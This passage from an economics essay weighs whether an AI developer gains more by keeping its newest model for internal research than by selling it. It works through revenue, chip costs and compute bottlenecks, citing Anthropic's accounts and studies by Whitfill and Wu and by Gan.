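### Keeping the best model for research

A developer can also benefit from a model without selling it. Suppose the company spends $100 million a month on research, and its newest model makes that research 30% more productive. The model is then worth $30 million a month to the company, although none of this appears as revenue. Like UberTool, Hanson's imaginary company, the developer benefits directly from using its own technology, so it doesn't need customers and no cloud company takes a fee.

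Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI does the work of improving AI. He says the company expects to lose to its competitors if it doesn't achieve this.

Selling a model doesn't stop its developer from using it. One reason to withhold it would be to free scarce chips for research, but Anthropic's accounts suggest that this is an expensive way to get them. In the first half of 2026, each dollar it spent on serving customers brought in about $5.50 on average after sales costs, so moving $1 billion of chips from customers to research would have cost it about $5.5 billion of income. Renting more chips is cheaper unless the price is more than five times the usual level. When Anthropic ran short in the third quarter, it paid high prices for extra computing power and kept its customers.

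The other reason is to stop rivals from using the model to speed up their own research or from training on its answers. In the assistant example, a better model earned its developer $15 million a month, so the developer gives up $60 million by keeping it private for four months. If the model makes research 30% faster, the developer gains just over a month on rivals that would otherwise have bought access to it. If users pay $15 a month for a four-month lead, the extra month or so is worth $4.50 a month per user, and a million users would take more than 13 months to make up the $60 million. If the model makes research three times as fast, the developer gains eight months, and the extra lead makes up the $60 million in two months.

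Keeping a model private makes sense only if the model greatly helps the developer's own research and someone can pay for the delay. A developer that sells its models can spend the income on more chips and learn from how customers use the models, while one that keeps them private has to rely on savings, investors or a rich parent company. Google could pay for a long delay with its advertising profits. Anthropic would put most of its revenue at risk if it held back every new model for six months, since its customers mainly buy the newest ones.

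The strength of the effect is uncertain. In his model, Gan assumes that research with the same computing power becomes ten times as fast by the end of the period. Under that assumption, three racing developers take about 15 months to get halfway and three more months to finish.

AI can speed up a project only as much as its slowest part allows. If researchers spend half of a project writing code and the other half waiting for experiments to run, AI that writes the code instantly makes the project at most twice as fast. AI could speed it up further by choosing more useful experiments, so that researchers need fewer of them.

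Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined this limit in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. More research work could make up for less computing power in one version of their analysis, but not in a second version that accounted for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier. With so little data, they could not determine which version was right. If the second is right, a developer that keeps its best model private will still need to buy far more chips, and it will have given up sales that could have paid for them.
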